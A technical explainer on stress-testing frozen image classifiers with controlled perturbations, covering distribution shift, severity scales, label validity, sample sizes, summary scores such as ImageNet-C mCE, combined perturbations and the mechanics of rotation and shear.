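# Stress-testing a trained image classifier under distribution shift and noise without retraining

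## What a frozen classifier is and why it is tested by altering its inputs

An image classifier is a program or device that assigns an image to one class from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9 or "healthy" and "diseased". Its answers depend on its weights, which are numbers that a training procedure sets using a large collection of labelled images. A frozen classifier is a trained model whose weights stay fixed during testing and use. Many classifiers run frozen for years while their cameras age and the samples they photograph change.

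A stress test measures how much of that change a frozen classifier tolerates. The tester takes images whose correct classes are already known and alters them in a controlled way, such as by rotating them 10 degrees or adding noise. The tester then counts how many the classifier still gets right. Each defined change is called a perturbation, and its size is called the severity. The tester raises the severity step by step, past anything in the training images. Because the classifier stays the same, any loss of accuracy comes from the change in the images.

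### From pixels to a class and a confidence

A classifier receives a greyscale image as a list of brightness values, one per pixel. The images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, measure 28 by 28 pixels, so each is a list of 784 numbers. The simplest classifiers multiply each number by a weight and add up the results, with a separate set of weights for each class. A neural network repeats this in layers, with a nonlinear step between them. Both kinds of classifier produce one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the answer.

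Vonk, de Jong and colleagues (2026) describe a simple classifier in *Broadband, compact, and training-free optical processors for parallel image classification*. They averaged the training images of each digit to make ten blurry templates, then used each template to shape a pattern of fine ripples on a silver surface 40 micrometres across. Each pattern sends light in a different direction. An image of a zero overlaps most with the zero template, so the zero direction should be the brightest when that image falls on the silver. The scores are the ten brightnesses, corrected because some digits cover more area than others. On 10,000 test images, the brightest direction was correct 76% of the time, and a small electronic correction to the ten readings raised that to 84%.

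Most neural networks go one step further and turn the scores into confidences. The usual formula is the softmax function:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_k is the score for class k, p_k is the confidence in that class, and the sum runs over all classes. Scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 become confidences of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The confidences always add up to 1, even when the image belongs to none of the classes. A digit classifier given a photograph of a shoe, or pure static, may assign nearly all of that total to one digit. The formula does not measure how closely the image resembles the training images.

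### Held-out accuracy and distribution shift

Developers normally report accuracy on held-out images, which they set aside before training. This is a sound check against memorisation, and it is statistically precise. If a classifier gets 95% of 10,000 held-out images right, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points. However, held-out images usually come from the same cameras and sites as the training images and are prepared in the same way, and the standard error puts no bound on accuracy for images from other sources.

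A model's score can drop sharply when its inputs are noisier than the images it was trained on. *The Lift Spectrum* (2026) tested this on segmentation, a related task in which the model marks which pixels belong to a digit. A model trained on clean images scored 57.9 on a 100-point measure of overlap with the correct region when the signal-to-noise ratio was 40 decibels. Its score fell to 36.0 at 20 decibels and 13.2 at 15 decibels, where a lower ratio means more noise.

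Results on clean held-out data can also be a poor guide to which model to choose for noisier data. In *Agentic Autoresearch for CT Reconstruction* (2026), which concerns programs that build images from X-ray scans rather than classifiers, the ranking of models on clean data was almost unrelated to their ranking on noisier data. The rank correlation was about 0.04, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

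The general name for the problem is distribution shift, a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is given later. If x stands for an image and y for its correct class, training images follow some joint distribution p(x, y), and a shift is any change in it. Three kinds matter here:

- In covariate shift the images change, but the rule that links an image to its class does not. A hospital replaces its scanner, and the same disease now appears with more grain.
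- In label shift the class frequencies change, while the images within each class look as they did before. The hospital starts to receive referrals from a specialist clinic, and a disease that affected 2% of patients now affects 30%.
- In concept shift the labels change their meaning. Doctors revise the diagnostic criteria, and a scan that used to count as healthy now counts as early disease.

The tests in this report address only covariate shift. Each altered image keeps its original label, so the class frequencies and the meaning of the classes don't change. The label stays correct only if the alteration leaves the class recognisable. A 6 turned upside down, for example, becomes a 9. A classifier that passes every rotation and noise test may still do badly when a disease it detects becomes more common or the definition of that disease changes.

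A standard defence against covariate shift is augmentation, in which developers add altered copies of the training images so that the model learns to tolerate the alteration. The training range is the span of severities in the training images, including those copies. *Scale-, shift- and rotation-invariant diffractive optical networks* (2020) applied augmentation to optical classifiers, training them on randomly shifted inputs and then plotting accuracy over a range of test shifts.

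Augmentation helps most near the severities it covers. *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (2026) compared networks trained and tested at many levels of corruption. Accuracy fell steadily as the test images became more corrupted, and the best training level for each test level was about the same as that test level. A developer therefore has to guess how corrupted future images will be. When the test level was unknown, the best single training level in those experiments was about 0.65.

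The benefit of training on altered inputs can also extend to alterations that the developer never included. *Robust class-gated single-pixel diffractive optical neural network with random-aberration-aware training* (Liu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes an optical classifier that was very sensitive to misalignment. An offset of 10% of the detector region's diameter reduced its accuracy on digits to below 80%. After retraining with random distortions to the phase of the light, but no offsets, its accuracy stayed above 88% at offsets of more than 26%. This is apparently because some phase distortions move the light sideways much as a misalignment does. Nobody could have determined the new tolerance from the list of augmentations without testing the classifier.

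### Reasons for leaving the weights alone

The obvious response to a shift is to collect new images and retrain, but some hardware doesn't allow it. In the silver device of Vonk and colleagues, the shape of the surface sets the weights, so changing them means making another surface. Hiremath (2026), in *Photonic AI*, notes that passive optical classifiers in general have their weights set by fabrication and cannot load new ones. Yin, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *ReDON*, compare such devices to read-only memory and propose a design that keeps the fixed optical layers but adds adjustable electronics around them. Some optical classifiers are not frozen. The device that Liu and colleagues tested displays its patterns on a reprogrammable mirror array, and a review by Hadia, Tsilipakos and colleagues (2026), *Metadevices that compute*, describes a broad movement from fixed optical operations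 towards reconfigurable and trainable ones. Even the silver device has one part that its owner could refit, the electronic correction that raised its accuracy from 76% to 84%.

In medicine, the obstacles to retraining are legal and clinical. Fibresolve is a machine-learning system that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it as a locked device, so a hospital with a new scanner cannot retrain it on local patients. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes an update that the manufacturer made under a change plan the FDA had approved with the original device. The updated version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, on patients who were not in its training data. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations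 for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer with such a plan can make the changes it describes without a new submission for each one. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found a plan for only 28 of the 168 devices that the agency authorised in 2024.

Suppose a factory buys an inspection camera with a built-in classifier. The supplier may keep the weights and training images private, so the factory cannot retrain the model. It can still run a stress test, which requires only putting images in and reading the answers. *TestifAI* (2026) evaluated unmodified, publicly available classifiers, including one that scores 94.7% on a standard set of small colour photographs. It measured their robustness to changes such as shear, motion blur, brightness and shot noise (the random variation that comes from counting individual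 photons or electrons).

New images often lack the labels needed to retrain a classifier or measure its accuracy on them. A hospital that installs a new scanner has images within a day, but biopsies and follow-up visits may take months to confirm what they show. In the meantime, the hospital can test the classifier on altered copies of older, labeled images, because each copy keeps its original's label. However, an artificial alteration may not match how the new scanner changes the images.

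Scientific archives differ in that retraining may be possible but still unwise. An observatory might have used one classifier to sort ten years of galaxy images by shape. If it switches to a retrained model in year eleven, an apparent rise in spiral galaxies could be real or could come from the new weights. It could reprocess the whole archive, but every published result that relied on the old catalogue would then need checking. Keeping the old model is reasonable if the observatory knows how noisy or blurred an image can get before the model misclassifies it.

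Retraining also leaves open the question of where a classifier fails. It can move the point of failure a long way, but the new point still has to be found by testing. When *The Lift Spectrum* retrained its model at 20 decibels, the model's score at that level rose from 36.0 to 57.8, almost the same as on clean images. The retrained model scored 49.1 at 15 decibels, a level not used in training, and 33.5 at 10 decibels.

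### Adversarial attacks and test-time adaptation

In a stress test, the tester picks a kind of perturbation and a severity, applies it to every image, and reports the average result. This suits disturbances such as dust and detector noise, which are not aimed at a classifier's weak points. Adversarial attacks are easy to confuse with stress tests because they also alter images and count errors, but an attacker looks for the small change δ that makes the classifier's error as large as possible, subject to a limit ε on the length of δ.

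Random and worst-case changes of the same size can affect a classifier very differently. Suppose each class score is a weighted sum of d pixel values, and let w be the list of weights for one class. A change of length ε can shift that score by at most ε‖w‖, which happens when the change lines up exactly with the weights. A random change of the same length typically shifts it by about ε‖w‖/√d. For a 28-by-28 digit, √d is 28, so random noise has about 1/28 of the worst-case effect. For a 224-by-224 colour photograph, it has about 1/388. Deep networks are not simple weighted sums, but the calculation shows why a classifier can tolerate visible noise and still fail on a change too small to see. A good stress-test result is therefore not evidence that a classifier is secure against an attacker.

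European law also separates the two. One paragraph of the AI Act's Article 15, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in their environment, and another covers adversarial examples. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

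Test-time adaptation differs in another way, because it adjusts the model to new, unlabelled images as they arrive. One common method recalculates the averages that a network uses to normalise its internal signals. Another takes small training steps that make the answers more confident. Either may raise accuracy, but the result then describes the adapted model instead of the original, and it can depend on the order of the images. Corrections to the input, such as removing noise from an image before classification, leave the weights unchanged.

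A tester can also let the classifier adapt by accident. Vonk and colleagues divide the brightness in each direction by its average over all their measurements, which is a sensible way to compare digits of different sizes. But if a tester recalculated those averages on each batch of altered images, the classifier would adjust to the alteration, and the test could overstate its tolerance in use. Freezing a classifier therefore has to include fixing averages like these, along with the weights and any other stored numbers used to get from the image to the answer.

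With all those numbers fixed, the tester can plot accuracy against severity and read off a tolerance limit, the largest severity up to which accuracy stays above a threshold chosen in advance. People can use this limit to judge how far conditions may drift before they should stop trusting this particular model.

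## Designing the test: severity levels, valid labels and enough images

The tolerance limit depends partly on choices that the tester makes before running the classifier. *Predicting the Reliability of an Image Classifier under Image Distortion* (Nguyen, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) describes a neural network that classified 99% of a set of small photographs correctly, but only 82% after they were rotated by 20 degrees, although people could still recognise the objects easily. At 20 degrees, the network fails if the accuracy threshold is 95% but passes if it is 80%. A tester who picks the threshold after seeing the 82% can report whichever result is more convenient.

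### The procedure step by step

1. Fix the classifier, including its preprocessing, which is the resizing, cropping and brightness scaling that each image goes through before it reaches the weights.
2. Choose one perturbation and list the severities to test, in physical units where possible. Include zero, and go past the largest value that seems plausible in use.
3. Mark the training range on the severity axis.
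4. Set the accuracy threshold.
5. Apply every severity to the same labelled images. Make the change at the point where the real disturbance would enter, which is usually before the preprocessing.
6. Record the predicted class and the confidence for every image at every severity, along with any random seeds.
7. Plot accuracy against severity. This is the accuracy curve.
8. Read off the tolerance limit from the tested severities.

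Suppose a classifier's training images included rotations of up to 10 degrees. A tester sets a threshold of 85%, then rotates 1,000 images by different angles.

| Rotation (degrees) | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct out of 1,000 | 950 | 948 | 935 | 902 | 841 | 730 | 580 |

The tolerance limit is 15 degrees, which is 5 degrees past the training range. Accuracy at 20 degrees is just under the 85% threshold, but the margin of error is 2.3 percentage points, so the true accuracy could be above the threshold. The first clear failure is at 25 degrees.

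Stating severity in physical units lets other people use the result, because a microscope operator can measure an angle or a shift in pixels but not "severity 3". Noise is harder to state this way, because expressing it in electrons requires measurements from the detector.

The scale also has to run from mild to severe, and a higher setting does not always produce a stronger perturbation. Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui (2027), in *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?*, tested classifiers of point clouds, which are sets of points on the surface of a three-dimensional object. Their software could turn an object by the same angle about all three axes in succession. They left this perturbation out of their results because the total rotation grows only until the angle set for each axis reaches about 90 degrees, then shrinks. If they had plotted performance against that angle, the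 classifiers would have seemed to recover at high severity.

A training range can have gaps. In one experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues trained networks on rotations spaced 30 degrees apart, with up to 8 degrees of random variation around each, which left gaps about 14 degrees wide. One network was 10.3 percentage points less accurate than a rotation-invariant reference model at the trained angles and 10.1 points less accurate in the gaps, so the gaps did no measurable harm. Another classifier might do worse in the gaps, and a tester who knows the training angles can test at and between those angles.

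In *Dealing with Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Arcaini, Bombarda and colleagues applied much the same procedure to a network that looks for breast cancer in small patches of tissue images. They chose ranges to match problems that can occur at a microscope, such as a shift of up to 4 pixels or a brightness change of up to 50% either way. They tested about 40 levels of each alteration and set the minimum accuracy at 80%. The network's accuracy on unaltered patches was 86.5%. Accuracy stayed above 80% at every level of rotation, shift and zoom, but at only 63% of the blur levels, 20% of the noise levels and 17% of the brightness levels.

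These percentages are the share of tested levels that pass, so they depend on where the tester ends the range. Extending the brightness range to 100% either way would roughly halve the 17%, although the network would be no worse. The tolerance limit, however, does not change when the tester adds higher severities.

### Controls for the code and for guessing

At zero severity, accuracy should equal the classifier's normal accuracy. The tester should check this by sending unaltered images through the same image-processing code as the altered ones, because the code can change images unintentionally, for example by rounding brightness values, reordering colour channels or compressing the file. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, saved their altered photographs as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with added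 noise also has slight compression damage. A fair zero-severity image for that test would be a clean photograph saved in the same way. For rotation, this check does not reveal the effects of interpolation or of filling in the empty corners, because turning an image by zero degrees moves no pixels.

The low end of the curve needs reference lines too. With ten equally common classes, guessing gives 10% accuracy, so a classifier whose curve flattens near 10% is doing no better than guessing. If the classes are unequal, the more useful line is the majority-class level, the accuracy of always answering with the most common class. About 72% of the patches in the tissue collection that Arcaini and colleagues used are benign, so a program that called every patch benign would score about 72% and miss every cancer. Their 80% threshold is only about 8 points above that. When a curve levels off near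 the majority-class line, the tester should check the accuracy for each class, because the classifier may be giving the same answer for every image.

### When an altered image no longer shows its class

If a tester turns a 6 by 180 degrees and keeps the label "6", a classifier that correctly reads the image as a 9 gets marked wrong. Testers have to check each class separately, since a 0 or an 8 keeps its label after the same turn. Some images, such as patches of tissue, have no upright position and are equally valid at any angle, which is why Arcaini and colleagues could test rotations through the full 360 degrees.

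Noise, blur and dirt make the class gradually harder to recognize, so the tester has to decide at what point the label stops being valid, usually by looking at the images. *SwordBench* (2026), which tests ways of steering a model's internal representation of an image, leaves out the highest of five severities in a standard set of altered photographs because the damage often hides the object. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) addresses the same problem in training by weakening a label as the image becomes more distorted. It compares several ways to decide how much to weaken it, including studies of human vision, the outputs of another model and measures of image similarity.

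Automatically filtering out invalid images can bias the test result. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to add gradually increasing snow and other changes to pictures, and some of the pictures stopped showing their class. An existing filter, which compares each picture with a text description, wrongly discarded 36% of the valid pictures in a hand-labelled sample. Many of these were hard to classify, so discarding them made the classifier look more robust than it was. A new filter that also compared each picture with its unaltered version wrongly discarded only 12% of the valid pictures and caught nearly as many of the invalid ones.

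Human judgement has a weakness as a standard: people can fail to see information that is still in the image. The alternative is to calculate a physical information limit, the point beyond which no method could tell the classes apart. Take two equally common classes with one known noise-free image each, and let D be the distance between the two lists of pixel values. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. The best possible classifier picks whichever noise-free image is closer, and its error rate is

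error = Φ(−D / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The lowest possible error rate is 2.3% when D is 4σ, 16% when D is 2σ and 31% when D equals σ. A classifier that is wrong 31% of the time at that last noise level has done as well as anything could.

This calculation requires a list of the noise-free images that each class can produce. A simulation of a scientific instrument can supply one, but nobody has such a list for photographs of dogs. The information limit also doesn't account for conventions. Turning a 6 upside down destroys no information, but the label becomes wrong because, by convention, the result is a 9.

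Human judgement is therefore the practical standard for everyday photographs. The information limit is better for instrument images with a known physical model, because experts may become unable to classify an image well before it loses the information needed to do so. If both limits are available, the tester can mark them on the severity axis and keep testing between them. Errors in that range are still failures of the classifier, even if no person could do better by eye.

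### How many images are enough

If a classifier gets a fraction p of n images right, the 95% margin of error is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 90% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points with 30 images, 3.4 with 300 and 1.9 with 1,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many images, and a margin of 1 point would take about 3,500. The formula behind these margins is rough for small samples. With 27 correct out of 30, it gives a range that extends past 100%, whereas the Wilson interval, a standard correction, gives 74% to 97%. Adding noise to each of 300 images five times averages out the randomness of the noise, but it doesn't produce 1,500 independent images because the test still contains only 300 different subjects.

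The point-cloud benchmark of Chowdhury and colleagues shows how small samples can give misleading results. They rotated each object through a full circle in 10-degree steps about four kinds of axis, giving 144 combinations of axis and angle. In an early version with 30 objects, the PointNet++ network seemed to fall behind the rotation-invariant reference model only past certain angles. The apparent threshold ranged from 10 to 110 degrees depending on the axis, and the gap never became steady for rotations about the vertical axis.

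All of these angles were due to chance. With 30 objects, a single object changes accuracy by 3.3 points, and the standard error at each angle was 3 to 8 points. With 300 objects, the pattern disappeared. PointNet++ was 10.3 points behind before any rotation and between 6.7 and 13.3 points behind at all 144 combinations, so its disadvantage had nothing to do with the angle. Someone who relied on the first version might have bought equipment to keep objects within a certain angle, with no benefit.

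Using the same images at every severity makes the comparisons sharper. Suppose a classifier gets 270 of 300 images right at zero severity and 255 right after a 10-degree turn, a drop of 5 points. If these results came from two separate sets of 300 images, the margin on the drop would be 5.3 points, and there might be no real drop. With the same images, the tester can count the changes. Say that 18 images went from right to wrong and 3 went from wrong to right. The other 279 add nothing to the drop, and the margin becomes

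1.96 × √((h + r − (h − r)²) / n) = 2.9 points

where h = 18/300 is the share that went wrong and r = 3/300 is the share that became right. The drop is now clearly real. An exact test (McNemar's test) gives odds of about 1 in 700 of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 3 if both directions were equally likely.

*What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts each image into one of five states: the classifier's answer goes from right to wrong, goes from wrong to right, stays right, stays the same wrong answer or changes to a different wrong answer. The fall in accuracy equals the share of images in the first state minus the share in the second, so it can be zero even if many answers have changed. The classifier can also become less confident in an answer that stays right. If a hospital sends every low-confidence scan to a doctor, a perturbation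 could greatly increase the doctors' workload without changing accuracy.

These are reasons to keep every prediction instead of only the totals, and the records can also guide later tests. Wei and colleagues used an existing collection in which each image also has copies re-photographed from a screen. To predict which copies a classifier would get wrong, they ranked the originals by how confident the classifier remained in the correct class when the images were artificially altered. On average over 44 classifiers, the 20% of images with the lowest confidence contained 67% of the failures under mild conditions, compared with 58% when the ranking used confidence on the unaltered images. The random seeds are also worth keeping. Wei and colleagues did not keep the seeds for their individual altered images, so nobody can recreate exactly the same pixels.

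Testing many severities also increases the risk of false alarms. Suppose rotation has no effect, and a tester compares each of 36 angles with no rotation at the usual 5% significance level. On average, 1.8 angles will look significant by chance. If the comparisons were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 84%. But they are not independent when every angle uses the same images. A few unlucky images can cause a dip in accuracy at several neighbouring angles, which looks more convincing than a dip at one.

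The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. Chowdhury and colleagues used it when they compared all ten pairs of five severities, requiring a level of 0.005 instead of 0.05. For their main tests, they chose the smallest effect worth detecting beforehand, then calculated how many objects they needed for an 80% chance of finding it. The most direct way to check an unexpected dip is to repeat that severity with new images.

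### Mean accuracy, worst-case accuracy and the ImageNet-C score

People often summarize the accuracy curve with mean accuracy, the average over all tested severities and perturbations, but this hides where the losses occur. A classifier that declines slowly can have the same mean as one that is perfect up to 20 degrees and useless afterwards. The mean also hides changes in ranking. When Dünkel and colleagues compared more than 40 classifiers, their ranking depended on the kind of change and its severity.

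Worst-case accuracy is the lowest accuracy over all tested conditions. *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation* (Dai and Berleant, 2021) compared two versions of the VGG-19 network trained on different images. Their mean accuracies over 69 test sets were almost the same, at 91.1% and 91.2%, but their worst results were 86.4% and 88.9%. The worst case is useful when a single bad condition could be dangerous, but it doesn't show how common that condition is. It also depends heavily on the most extreme severity tested, and the lowest of many noisy measurements tends to be too low.

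The best-known combined score comes from ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. They applied 15 kinds of alteration, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, to the test photographs of ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. Each kind has five severities. For each alteration c, they added up a classifier's error rates E over the five severities s and divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network:

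CE_c = Σ_s E(s, c) / Σ_s E_AlexNet(s, c)

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values, expressed as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better. Dividing by AlexNet's error stops the hardest alterations from dominating the average.

The mCE doesn't show the actual error rate. A value of 50 could mean 20% errors where AlexNet made 40%, or 45% where AlexNet made 90%. It also doesn't show differences between alterations. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7, but its values ranged from 57 for brightness to 89 for frosted-glass blur. And because the score uses total errors, a network can improve it just by doing better on clean images.

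Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a relative version, which first subtracts each network's error on clean images. By that measure, the networks they tested showed almost no improvement over AlexNet. Later researchers use the term effective robustness for robustness beyond what a model's clean accuracy would predict. These scores were designed for comparing models. The owner of one frozen classifier needs to know the severity at which it stops being reliable, which none of these scores measures.

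### Why single tests may not predict combinations

Real images often have several problems at once. If a classifier gets 90% right with a certain blur and 80% right with a certain change in brightness, the simplest guess for the combination is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. *TestifAI* starts from this product rule and tests it statistically. It compares the measured and predicted results for pairs of perturbations, divides each squared difference by its expected random variation, and adds these up. If the total is too large to be chance, the perturbations do not act independently.

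The rule needs correcting when accuracy on clean images is well below 100%. Suppose that accuracy is 90%, and each of two perturbations leaves it at 90%. The product is 81%, so the rule predicts a loss of 9 points even though neither perturbation lowers accuracy on its own. Dividing the product by the clean accuracy fixes this.

Even then, the prediction can be too high or too low. If the same difficult images fail under both perturbations, the combination does less damage than the rule predicts. If a classifier relies on edges when colours are poor and on colours when edges are blurred, losing both could do far more damage than predicted.

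The order of noise and rotation can matter too. Rotating an image means computing new pixel values from neighbouring ones. A new pixel midway between four old ones is their average, and averaging four independent noise values halves the standard deviation. Noise added before the rotation therefore ends up weaker than the same noise added afterwards. When a camera photographs a tilted object, the detector adds its noise last, so the realistic order is to rotate first. Dai and Berleant applied noise and rotation in both orders but summarised the results over all the test sets together, so their averages do not isolate the effect of order.

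The number of tests grows quickly when perturbations are combined. Three perturbations with six levels each, including zero, give 216 combinations, or 916 if each order is tested separately. *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness* (2023) tests all 30 ordered pairs of six alterations, but only a sample of the longer sequences.

Many combinations are also unrealistic. *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (2024) criticises standard tests for treating blur, contrast and noise as unrelated when they can share a cause. In dim light, for example, a photographer may open the aperture and raise the sensor's sensitivity, which increases both blur and noise. The paper's approach instead varies the lighting and camera settings, which then produce the image defects.

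In *TESTNAV*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) look for combinations of perturbations that lower accuracy a lot while keeping the image close to the original. They call a combination optimal if no other does better on one of these goals without doing worse on the other. They ran all 1,296 combinations of four perturbations at six levels to find the true optimal set. It included combinations of one, two, three and four perturbations, so testing perturbations one at a time would have missed some of the most informative failures. Their search method found the set after trying between 36% and 89% of the combinations, depending on the task, so at the upper end it saved little over testing them all.

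### Predicting which severities are reliable

Another way to save effort is to measure some combinations and predict the rest. *TestifAI* runs all the tests with one or two perturbations, then trains a separate model on the results to predict accuracy with three or four. Across the 216 combinations of three perturbations, over 90% of its estimates were within 10 points of the true accuracy, although that figure includes the combinations it had trained on. It had no training results for the region where all three perturbations were severe, and its estimate of average accuracy there was off by up to 10.9 points.

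Nguyen and colleagues instead predict whether accuracy at a given combination of severities is above the threshold h. They varied rotation, zoom, horizontal shift, vertical shift, brightness and rain together. Reliable combinations are rare. For the small-photograph classifier, with h set at 85%, only 212 of 4,096 combinations on a test grid passed. Random sampling therefore mostly finds failures, and 600 random combinations included just 27 reliable ones.

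Their method chooses the combinations one at a time. After measuring accuracy at a few random points, it fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimated accuracy μ and an uncertainty σ for every untested combination. It then tests the combination with the highest value of

βσ + (μ − h)

where β sets the weight on uncertainty. This favours combinations that will probably pass, along with those about which little is known. After each measurement the method updates the model and chooses again. With the same budget of 600, it found 130 reliable combinations instead of 27. The method then creates additional artificial examples of reliable combinations by blending real ones, and trains an ordinary classifier to separate reliable from unreliable.

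On six image collections, the F1 score of these predictions ranged from 0.53 to 0.80. F1 combines the share of "reliable" predictions that are correct with the share of truly reliable combinations that the method finds, and a perfect score is 1. Plain accuracy would be misleading because a program that always answered "unreliable" would be right at least 94% of the time. For the small photographs, the F1 score was 0.76, compared with 0.73 for random sampling with the same blending step, so choosing the test points carefully helped only a little.

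If both shares were 0.76, about a quarter of the combinations the method labelled reliable would fail, which is too many for a safety decision. The predictions are more useful for choosing what to test next, and the tester should measure accuracy directly at any combination the classifier will have to handle.

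## Rotation and shear

A camera mounted at a slight tilt rotates every image it takes, and a scanner whose rows drift steadily sideways shears the images it produces. A tester can imitate both with a few lines of code, but the code also adds blur, empty corners and other side effects that can cause errors that look like a failure to handle rotation.

### How software turns or shears an image

Place the origin at the centre of the image, with x pointing right and y pointing up. Rotation by an angle θ and horizontal shear by a factor k have the matrices

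R = [cos θ, −sin θ; sin θ, cos θ]

S = [1, k; 0, 1]

where a semicolon separates the two rows. Rotation moves the point (x, y) to (x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ). Shear moves it to (x + ky, y), so each row slides sideways in proportion to its height.

If software moved each original pixel to its new place, most would land between the points of the output grid, and some output pixels would receive nothing. Software therefore works backwards, which is called inverse mapping. For each output pixel (x′, y′), it calculates the point in the original that the pixel came from. For rotation this is

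x = x′ cos θ + y′ sin θ

y = −x′ sin θ + y′ cos θ

and for shear it is x = x′ − ky′, y = y′.

With a 30-degree rotation, for example, the output pixel at (10, 4) comes from (10.66, −1.54), where the original has no pixel. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest one, at (11, −2). Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels:

value = (1 − a)(1 − b) I(i, j) + a(1 − b) I(i+1, j) + (1 − a)b I(i, j+1) + ab I(i+1, j+1)

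Here I is the original brightness, i = 10 and j = −2 mark the lower left of the four pixels, and a = 0.66 and b = 0.46 are the distances from it. The four weights are 18%, 35%, 16% and 31%. Bicubic interpolation uses 16 pixels and usually keeps edges sharper. Calculating new pixel values in this way is called resampling.

Rotating a square image by 90, 180 or 270 degrees only rearranges its pixels, while rotating it by 45 degrees mixes their values (*REViT*, 2026).

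### Shear changes an object's shape

Unlike rotation, which preserves all lengths and angles, shear changes some of them. With k = 0.5, horizontal edges stay horizontal but vertical edges tilt by 26.6 degrees, so a square becomes a parallelogram. Imperfect lenses can distort electron diffraction patterns in a similar way.

The singular values of a matrix are the largest and smallest factors by which it stretches any length. For shear they are

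σ = (√(k² + 4) ± k) / 2

With k = 0.5, the shear's singular values are 1.28 and 0.78, so it stretches one direction by about 28% and shrinks the perpendicular direction by about 22%. A circle becomes an ellipse of the same area, 1.64 times as long as it is wide. For rotation, both singular values are 1 at every angle.

Shear includes some rotation. The shear matrix for k = 0.5 equals a pure stretch followed by a clockwise rotation of arctan(k/2), or about 14 degrees. If a classifier fails at this shear, the tester can try the rotation alone. If the classifier passes that test, the stretch is the more likely cause of the failure.

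Some programs take shear as an angle instead of a factor, so a report should say which one it uses. A shear angle of 25 degrees corresponds to a factor of k = 0.47.

### Why convolution tolerates shifts but not turns

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the results. Because the network uses the same filter everywhere, moving an object 5 pixels to the right moves the filter's responses 5 pixels to the right and otherwise leaves them unchanged.

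A network f is equivariant to an alteration g if f(g(x)) = g(f(x)). A classifier should be invariant, with f(g(x)) = f(x), because its answer should stay the same when the image is altered. Many networks are approximately invariant to shifts because they average the responses over the whole image before choosing a class.

The tolerance is only approximate because networks skip positions to save computation, objects can slide past the edge of the image, and some networks end with a layer that has separate weights for each position. In *S2P-Net*, Heruth (2026) tested a network of this last kind on photographs of four industrial parts. Moving the parts by 5% of the image width lowered its accuracy from 100% to 95.8%, and moving them by 20% lowered it to 51.1%.

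Convolution has no built-in mechanism for handling rotation. A filter that measures how brightness changes from left to right responds fully to a vertical edge and not at all to a horizontal one. As an edge rotates away from vertical, the response falls roughly as the cosine of the angle, to 98% at 10 degrees and 87% at 30 degrees, which helps explain why networks often cope with small rotations. Shear also changes the angles at which edges meet, because it tilts vertical edges and leaves horizontal ones alone.

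### What augmentation adds

A network trained on rotated copies of its training images can learn filters for other orientations. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) trained networks on images randomly rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by up to about 10% of the image size. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, this raised accuracy on random rotations within the training range from 75% to 91%.

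The benefit was much smaller on ImageNet, where accuracy on random rotations rose only from 67.9% to 69.3%. Accuracy on unrotated photographs fell from 76.0% to 66.0%. Training with rotations of up to 40 degrees gave similar results on tests with rotations of up to 30 degrees. Training on a wide range of rotations is therefore not enough to show that a classifier handles rotation well.

Augmentation may help very little outside the training range. Gandikota, Geiping and colleagues (2021), in *Training or Architecture?*, found an extreme example when they changed the size of point clouds. A network trained on objects scaled by 0.8 to 1.25 was 86% accurate at normal size but averaged 24% over scales from 0.001 to 1,000. Training on that entire span raised the average to 41% but reduced accuracy at normal size to 31%. No camera produces changes this large, but the result shows that widening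 a training range can greatly reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs.

The tester should mark separate training ranges for rotation and shear. A shear of 0.5 combines a 14-degree turn with a stretch. Rotated training images may help with the turn, but they contain no examples of the stretch.

### Empty corners and lost content

Turning a square image inside a square frame pushes its corners out of view and leaves four empty triangles. For angles up to 90 degrees, the empty share of the frame is

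sin 2θ / (1 + sin θ + cos θ)²

Rotating a square image about its centre within a fixed frame leaves 7% of the frame empty at 10 degrees, 15% at 30 degrees and 17% at 45 degrees, and cuts off an equal share of the original image. A horizontal shear of k about the centre leaves k/4 of the frame empty, or 12.5% when k is 0.5.

Rotating or shearing an image of a white digit on a black background removes nothing important, and black filling matches the existing background. In a photograph of a street, the same filling creates large black triangles that the training images may never have contained.

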